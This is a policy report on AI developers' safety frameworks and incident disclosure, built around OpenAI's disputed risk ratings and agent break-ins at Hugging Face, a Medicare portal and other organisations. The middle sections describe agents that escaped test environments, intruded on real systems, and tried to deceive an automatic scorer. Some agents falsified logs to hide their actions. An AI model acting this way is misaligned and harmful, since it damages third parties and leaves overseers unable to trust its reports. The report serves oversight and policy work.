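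The system card also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the requirement anyway. The company reviewed internal use of the model only after it had happened, and conceded that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Its defence therefore depends on claiming both that the framework contains the extra condition and that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

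The wording mostly supports the critics, because the condition appears in the description of the risk and not in the requirement. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had listed misalignment safeguards, with a "probably", among the consequences of a High cyber rating. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. The section on long-range autonomy is less clear. There, OpenAI suggests requiring a misalignment report for any model with High capabilities in any tracked area. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could be read as applying only to models that already have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible, because a model that can't act alone for long is less able to escape oversight.

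OpenAI's second claim is weaker. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that these tests and the judgement of internal experts showed that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project objected that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Even on its own reading, OpenAI had exempted itself from a safeguard because it judged that the model lacked an ability it could not measure well.

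Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The safeguards have since changed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. This partly meets the critics' demand, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its own rules in February.

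### Whether an OpenAI model was already "Critical"

The argument resumed in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Calvin thought the unreleased model seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level.

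A model meets the cybersecurity definition if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. But according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, he also recognised that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit than any used in the attack, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. This objection applies only to the first part of the definition. Under the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy wasn't new, that the targets weren't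 well protected, or that the models had been given more than a general goal.

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models met the definition and promised a technical report instead. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack fell short of Critical, the company needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", had been assessed as High. It did not name the unreleased model or explain why the attack fell short of Critical.

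That statement was mainly about Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In February, the same degree of doubt had led it to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. This time OpenAI tightened its security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, but it did not yet fully treat the model as Critical. The difference is understandable because the higher rating requires much more. But it means that "cannot rule out" has different consequences at different levels, a rule the framework doesn't state.

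On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, so the unreleased model from July had not received that rating. The new evidence was stronger than a benchmark score. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system and built working exploits for them. Johnston had thought that evidence such as a kernel flaw might be necessary. Other security researchers can confirm such a flaw once the affected company has fixed it and OpenAI has published the details, so this claim is easier to check than most. It is less clear how many systems count as "many".

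Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI had promised to halt development only until it specified safeguards for the Critical level, so the release did not necessarily break that promise. The 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards. To check whether OpenAI kept the promise, an official would need to know what standard it adopted, when it did so, and what work on Astra continued before then.

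OpenAI's safeguards in August relied partly on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a substantial decline in how well such reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Readers therefore need to know how much of the safety argument still depended on those monitors.

### When developers change their promises

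OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after it raised that possibility for Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to The Next Web. It promised to involve outside organisations. Accounts also differed on who was responsible for the old version. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

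Revisions can drop a whole category of risk from a safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as a risk under its framework (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage policies would cover the problem instead. The same revision allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announced a change once they know that the safeguards have changed.

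Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If one careful company pauses and the others don't, less careful companies may build the most powerful models. But a commitment that depends on what competitors do is harder to enforce, because an official would have to judge the competitors' conduct as well. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic had already deleted a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

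Gallagher argues that this change has little legal effect because Anthropic had moved its legal obligations to a separate document. To comply with SB 53, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. In her account, this framework defines levels of risk but sets no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, but would learn little about whether the company had kept the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's employer campaigns for stricter rules, but officials can check this point by comparing the two documents.

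A developer can also keep the wording of a promise and dispute what it covers. In August 2025 xAI set an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Having a numerical limit made the problem immediately visible, but xAI had not stated which models the limit covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, which is close enough to the limit to raise the question of whether xAI had trained it to pass.

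Google had a similar dispute over the word "material". Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run additional ones. A score on one test doesn't prove a model has become more dangerous, but defining "material" as a number of points would have left less room for dispute.

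In November 2026, OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In December, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide rules that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They suggested basing those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, because the company calculated them on internal code.

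## What is reported about internal use and incidents

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the company's usual model reports would not have covered it.

A report on a released model can miss the same risk, because companies run their models differently in-house. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, took part in the attack while OpenAI was testing it without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can be more than 100 times lower with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A system card that accurately describes the public product could therefore omit what the same model might do in a test environment.

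Rules on internal deployment can also be too narrow. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, as did three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed the same month. OpenAI found another case, in Australia, while reviewing old training and test runs. A duty to report only on employees' use of models might not have covered any of these incidents.

Model reports also leave out what happens after release. OpenAI's August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol kept the old name, and Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap came to light long after readers had relied on the earlier reports. A developer could keep a dated list of changes to each model and its safeguards, as Anthropic does for its safety policy. Periodic risk reports also help, but they come out months apart. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in April, so even if the company had noticed it immediately, readers who depended on its risk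 reports would have waited until August to learn of it.

### Three disclosure timelines

| 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Discovery by the developer | 19–20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, except one organisation not yet reached |
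| Notice to government | None mentioned in OpenAI's announcement | 10 September | None mentioned in Anthropic's post |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | 30 July |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on the company's own network. They compared evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

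OpenAI's first announcement (2026), a day later, named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable second model, and said both were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. It did not say when the break-in happened or how many agents were involved. OpenAI called the second model "pre-release", then said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. The correction matters because the public can eventually expect a model report on a pre-release model, but not on a research prototype. In the same update, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on other companies' services.

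It was also unclear whether OpenAI had told the US government. The National (2026) asked the FBI, which declined to comment, and OpenAI, which had not replied by publication. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The July announcement left out the warnings that came before the attack. OpenAI disclosed them five weeks later in its technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and repaired it. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.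 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) called this a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them.

The Australian case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed billions of past runs, and its security team had a record of the incident by 12 August.

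OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days after that. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email. OpenAI had better government contacts than that inbox. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

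Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. OpenAI then said in a statement, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that its review had found "no evidence of patient records being accessed". The company also acknowledged activity on several other Australian government websites and services.

OpenAI's email to the agency had gone further, reporting no evidence that the model had accessed credentials such as passwords. By October OpenAI was saying that the model had obtained credentials, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). EconoTimes didn't specify which ones, so they may have been unimportant. But if the later account is right, an agency that trusted the email could have left the exposed credentials unchanged.

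Two days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Within a day it had identified six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) six days later. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything, and the earliest incidents had gone undetected for about three months.

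Anthropic named the two released models involved and described a third as an internal research model. It explained that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet, and it disclosed that the worst incident exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. It did not name the victims, which protects them, but it also did not give the date of each incident. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for now. The count also turned out to be incomplete, since EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases by October.

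Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because it had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation. This explains why the models attacked real targets in the first place, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Readers can challenge Anthropic's judgement only because the post includes the facts on both sides as well as its conclusion.

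### What outsiders added at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as an outside investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered the incident from the first signs in May to the company's planned repairs. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why.

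The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and a copy of the messages the agents had left for one another. They estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

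Wijk and colleagues' most useful conclusion was that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its technical report, OpenAI explained that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, came closer to Wijk and colleagues' view, noting that many agents kept attacking after they already had the right answer. The difference affects the remedy, because moving the answers somewhere safer would stop agents from stealing them but would do little about agents that set out to deceive whoever grades their work.

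Hugging Face could not settle this question, because it saw only what the agents did on its servers. One of its staff told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the magazine suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. But Wijk and colleagues found agents in the transcripts that recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and still joined it.

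The investigators also found that the evidence was not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to hide their actions from the scorer. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An official who receives a company's logs after an incident would want to know whether the system under investigation could have altered them.

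OpenAI set limits on this work. It chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts they flagged, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work does not confirm the report's claims about the warnings in May and June.

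The investigators also could not run the prototype, and they had far too much material to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They were nonetheless grateful for OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American air crashes. Evaluators who worked permanently inside the company would at least not have to negotiate access after each incident.

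METR itself wants later investigations to answer questions that the August investigation did not cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists these questions, which include whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's repairs address that cause.

### The fields of an incident report

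The three cases show what a report should contain, mostly through details that were missing, late or wrong.

| Field | What the developer should disclose | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model and version, and whether it was in training, testing, staff use or public use | OpenAI first described its research prototype as "pre-release" |
| Actions | What the system did, when, and what it read, copied or changed | OpenAI's first announcement had no dates for the break-in |
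| Permissions | What the developer allowed, what it told the system, and what the system could actually reach | Anthropic told its models they had no internet access when they did |
| Safeguards | Which protections were off on purpose, and which were on but failed | OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber filters for the test |
| Detection | The dates of the first warning, of recognition and of containment, and who noticed | OpenAI disclosed the May and June warnings only in August |
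| Parties affected | Who they are, what they lost and when the developer told them | Anthropic had not yet reached one of three organisations |
| Changes | What the developer fixed, when, and how it tested the repair | OpenAI's agents were back online soon after the July repairs |
| Evidence | Which records exist, what is missing from them, and any later corrections | Agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

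The public version can leave out how an intrusion worked, because readers can judge the fields above without those details. A regulator may need them in confidence. OpenAI reported one of the software flaws to the product's maker on 6 July, long before it published anything.

A report on time to detection needs more than one date. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. But the first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. Both figures are correct, but a reader given only the first might conclude that OpenAI needed better alarms. The longer timeline shows that staff had already seen the problem and the information did not reach the right people.

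In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A strict reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened only the second period. It might lengthen the first, because a company that rarely reviewed its logs would have little to report. If developers had to disclose both periods, officials could at least see which companies were slow to find incidents.

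Developers will also get things wrong in early reports. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Companies could therefore file a short notice first and a fuller report later, provided that they mark what they have changed. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI's revisions to its account were not a failure of reporting, but that changing the claims silently would have been. OpenAI put dates on its updates to the July announcement, so an official can compare them to see what the company knew at each stage.

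### Near misses and the case against wide reporting duties

In the United States, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose much of this. CNA explained in September that no broad federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A wider duty would also cover near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), such as the alert of 27 June.

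If companies had to report every time a model broke the rules of a test, regulators could receive more reports than they could read. Models break these rules often, usually by taking a trivial shortcut, and a company may run billions of tests. A duty limited to cases where a model gets past a security barrier or reaches an outside system would leave out most of the trivial ones. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, about one in 23,500, involved unauthorised access to a real organisation. The agency would still need staff to read the reports, since even OpenAI's single email to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half.

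The objection that penalties would discourage candour is harder to answer. Anthropic published its account voluntarily and described it as part of a "blameless" approach, in which staff look for causes rather than someone to blame. If each admission could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably write the reports and companies might search their logs less thoroughly, so officials would learn less despite receiving more documents.

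Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating accidents from near misses. Accidents must be reported to the NTSB. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports for enforcement, and someone who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so such a system can handle a large volume if it has analysts to sort the reports.

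Some evidence suggests that AI companies would benefit from a similar channel. Anthropic started looking for break-ins only because OpenAI had gone public, and within a day it found some dating back to April. If OpenAI had confidentially shared its warnings from May or June, Anthropic might have checked its test machines weeks earlier. Reports from individual employees could also help. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in May had information that the people handling the July outage lacked, and an outside analyst might have connected the two events.

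However, confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation. A pilot's report is one among thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the company even without naming it. Secrecy is also harder to justify when there is a victim. Neither of the organisations Anthropic reached knew about the break-ins until it told them, and a confidential report to a regulator would not have alerted them to change their passwords. Aviation's division would fit these cases fairly well. Developers would promptly notify victims and the authorities when a model gets into someone else's systems, and would report confidentially when it tries and fails.

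Australia plans to make reporting of AI safety incidents, including cyberattacks, compulsory within fixed periods. The review that followed the Medicare incident recommended this, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reported, and the government accepted the recommendation. HeadTopics expects companies that report on time to receive some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. This weakens the claim that such a duty would silence developers, though it is easy to support a rule before anyone has settled the deadline or the fines. The protection would have to depend on what a company reports as well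 as when, because otherwise a developer could qualify with a timely report that left out the credentials its model had taken.

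## Why developers leave details out

Companies rarely explain an omission, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what is missing. The likely causes are lack of time, the danger of publishing, trade secrecy, fear of lawsuits, competition and ignorance. Each can justify leaving out some details, but a company can also use it as an excuse for leaving out others. One way to tell a good reason from an excuse is to ask whether publishing the detail would do the harm the company fears.

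### Too little time before launch

Testers can run their final tests only when a model is nearly finished, and the company usually wants to release it soon afterwards. If testing runs late, the company has less time to analyse the results and write them up. Some reports are not published in time for the launch. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, and British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments, according to Stanford University (2025). Lack of time can't explain why Meta, which released Llama 4 in April 2025, had still published no technical report by December.

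Time pressure is a good reason for not running an experiment that is slow to organise, such as a human uplift trial, but a poor one for leaving out the number of questions in a test or the format of the answers, which the testers knew before they started.

A regulator could require a minimum period between the last test and the release. Developers would resist a long one, since every week of delay costs them sales. They could instead publish a short statement at launch, listing any unfinished tests, and a full report by a fixed date. The launch statement would still have to include the evidence behind the decision to release, because the full report would come too late for officials to prevent the release.

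California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their data before they offer the public a new system or a substantial update, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI. A rule like this prevents late reports, but a developer that is short of time can comply with a report that has little detail.

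### Tests that could help attackers or spoil

Developers have good reason to keep some test material private because publishing it would be dangerous. A question about why a virus culture failed, printed with its answer, is also laboratory advice, and anyone can copy and use a working jailbreak.

Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations are valid only if the questions are absent from the model's training data. The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge. Memorised answers to a virology test only make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a model that has learned the expected answers to an honesty test may pass it and still lie elsewhere.

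Neither argument applies to the number of questions, the scoring rule, the experts' qualifications or, in most cases, the passing score. These details don't help anyone grow a virus, and they can't be used to inflate a model's score. For the dangerous parts, a developer can mark each redaction, show the full text to an independent body, and publish a retired test question as a sample.

Faults in safeguards are a harder case. If Anthropic had announced the gap in its classifier before closing it, attackers could have used it. Once the company had closed the gap, this reason for secrecy no longer applied. Software companies often wait until a fix is available before publishing the details of a security flaw. A developer that withholds the details of a weakness could give the regulator a date by which it expects to disclose them, so that it doesn't keep withholding them after the danger has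 passed.

### Trade secrets and the xAI lawsuit

The trade-secret argument has reached the courts through AB 2013. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since 2022.

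xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general three days before that date. Its datasets, it argued, are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company claims that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. A day after suing, it published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it maintained that full compliance would require more.

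On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had argued mostly in generalities. It had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it had not claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He also thought it premature to call the law vague, noting that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

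xAI came closer on free speech, where the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that it would win, as MLex reported in *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The outcome depends largely on how strict a test the courts apply:

| Test | What it demands of the disclosure law | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose tightly | xAI |
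| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| Rational basis | It requires only factual, uncontroversial information and has a reasonable purpose | California |

xAI appealed, and three judges heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of the company's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and developers must comply with it in the meantime.

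OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts these summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose its secrets. But both summaries are general, especially OpenAI's, so they don't show that a detailed account would be harmless. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

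xAI's objection also appears to go beyond its datasets, since in April 2026 it sued Colorado over that state's AI law (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the company with the food, drug and car makers that fought disclosure laws, sometimes by claiming trade secrecy. Rashkovich isn't a neutral observer, because his organisation filed a brief against xAI. Other industries' exaggerations don't prove that xAI's claim is false, but they are a reason to ask for specifics, as the judge did.

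Information generally counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some contents of a safety report could meet that definition. An elicitation method that greatly improves a model's performance might also improve a competitor's product, and records of how much a model speeds up research could reveal a company's plans. But a competitor would probably gain little from learning how many virologists took a test.

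Confidential filing would solve much of this problem, because a regulator can examine a secret without revealing it to competitors. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve, though he acknowledges that they may weaken transparency. A regulator could limit any loss of transparency by requiring a company to identify each secret and explain its value.

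A duty to file reports in confidence might also be easier to defend in court than a duty to publish them. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, and judged it leniently because the summaries it requires help customers choose between products. A system card also helps customers choose, but a report on an unreleased model doesn't, so a court might be stricter about a duty to publish such a report. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, although opponents of the lawsuit think such a ruling is unlikely.

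### Legal exposure

A developer that promises a particular test within 30 days of every update can break that promise by being a day late, while a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to break. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because it had tied a particular safeguard to a particular risk level. If a law punishes false statements but not vague ones, a cautious lawyer will prefer vague wording.

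Shen and colleagues describe a similar incentive under AB 2013. A developer could rationally decide that breaking this disclosure law was cheaper than obeying it. California would probably enforce the law through its unfair competition statute, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a full account of the training data could give copyright owners evidence for much larger claims. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations.

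The incentive to leave details out is probably weaker for safety reports, because SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million and few people have grounds to sue over a test score. That could change after a disaster, when a victim's lawyer might quote a company's statement that it "could not rule out" a dangerous capability as proof that the company knew of the risk.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough records protect responsible developers. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was common. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat's owners for not fitting a working radio receiver, although other tugs commonly lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. So a developer could not rely on the defence that its competitors also documented little. The paper also cites research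 on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of risk management can greatly reduce liability.

This research concerns nuclear operators, and the benefit goes to companies whose records show they took care. A company that doubts its own conduct has reason to record less about it, or to avoid investigating it. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while operators formally followed procedure.

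Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to keep facts from a regulator, because the facts that would hurt a company in court are often the ones the regulator needs. It is a better reason to hesitate over forecasts, because an honest estimate can turn out badly wrong. A law could protect developers that give estimates in good faith and explain how they reached them, but this protection should not cover facts the company knows, such as the date of an incident. The law would also have to penalise missing answers, because otherwise developers would still be safest saying nothing.

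Kierans and colleagues suggest another incentive, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators for an accident. AI developers could earn a similar cap by having a federal body certify their safety practices. This would reward good records, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

### Competition

Wan and colleagues' transparency index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five rank in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

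The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14, so neither company was just keeping a safe place in the middle. The declines suggest that both expected little harm from disclosing less. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide differences between companies mainly to how much each prioritizes transparency, not to industry-wide pressures.

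A developer's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documents that ordinary users never read. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did, so a company can publish such facts and stay in business. But IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful model, so its details may be worth less to rivals.

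Safety reports also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because the developer that tests most thoroughly is likely to find the most problems. If it alone publishes how often its model attacked an unauthorised target, it may look worse than a competitor that never ran the test. This is a good reason to apply the same rule to every developer, but it does little to justify keeping the result from a regulator.

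A common duty to run certain tests and report the results would remove most of the disadvantage. It would have to cover foreign companies too, as AB 2013 does by applying to any system offered to Californians. But companies can lobby together to keep the standard low. AB 2013 originally required "a description" of the training data. After opponents complained about unclear terms, technical difficulty and trade secrets, legislators changed the wording to "a high-level summary", which is even vaguer.

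### Real uncertainty

Developers sometimes leave out an answer because nobody knows it. It can be hard to establish even whether a text was in a model's training data. Searching the data for matching strings of words misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models reproduced passages without having trained on any matching string. A developer's report of no overlap between its training data and a test may therefore be correct only under some definitions of overlap.

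Safety reports use terms that are hard to define, such as "significant" help to a novice. This uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range or say that the answer is unknown, but it doesn't justify leaving out the definition the developer used or the results it obtained. Without the definition, readers can't tell whether the developer chose the one that gave the most reassuring answer.

Only better research can fully solve this problem, and no deadline can guarantee that research will improve. In the meantime, a regulator could accept "unknown" as an answer if the developer explains what it tried and what evidence would settle the question. If several developers gave the same answer, officials would learn where public research funding might help most.

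### Whether disclosure rules change anything

Removing these causes would help little if disclosure achieved nothing. Shen and colleagues cite earlier legal scholarship finding that disclosure rules may be easy to adopt but may not protect anyone. They do not oppose transparency, and three of them also worked on the transparency index. They argue that policymakers commit three fallacies by assuming that a rule requires the right information, that companies will supply it accurately, and that disclosure will change behaviour.

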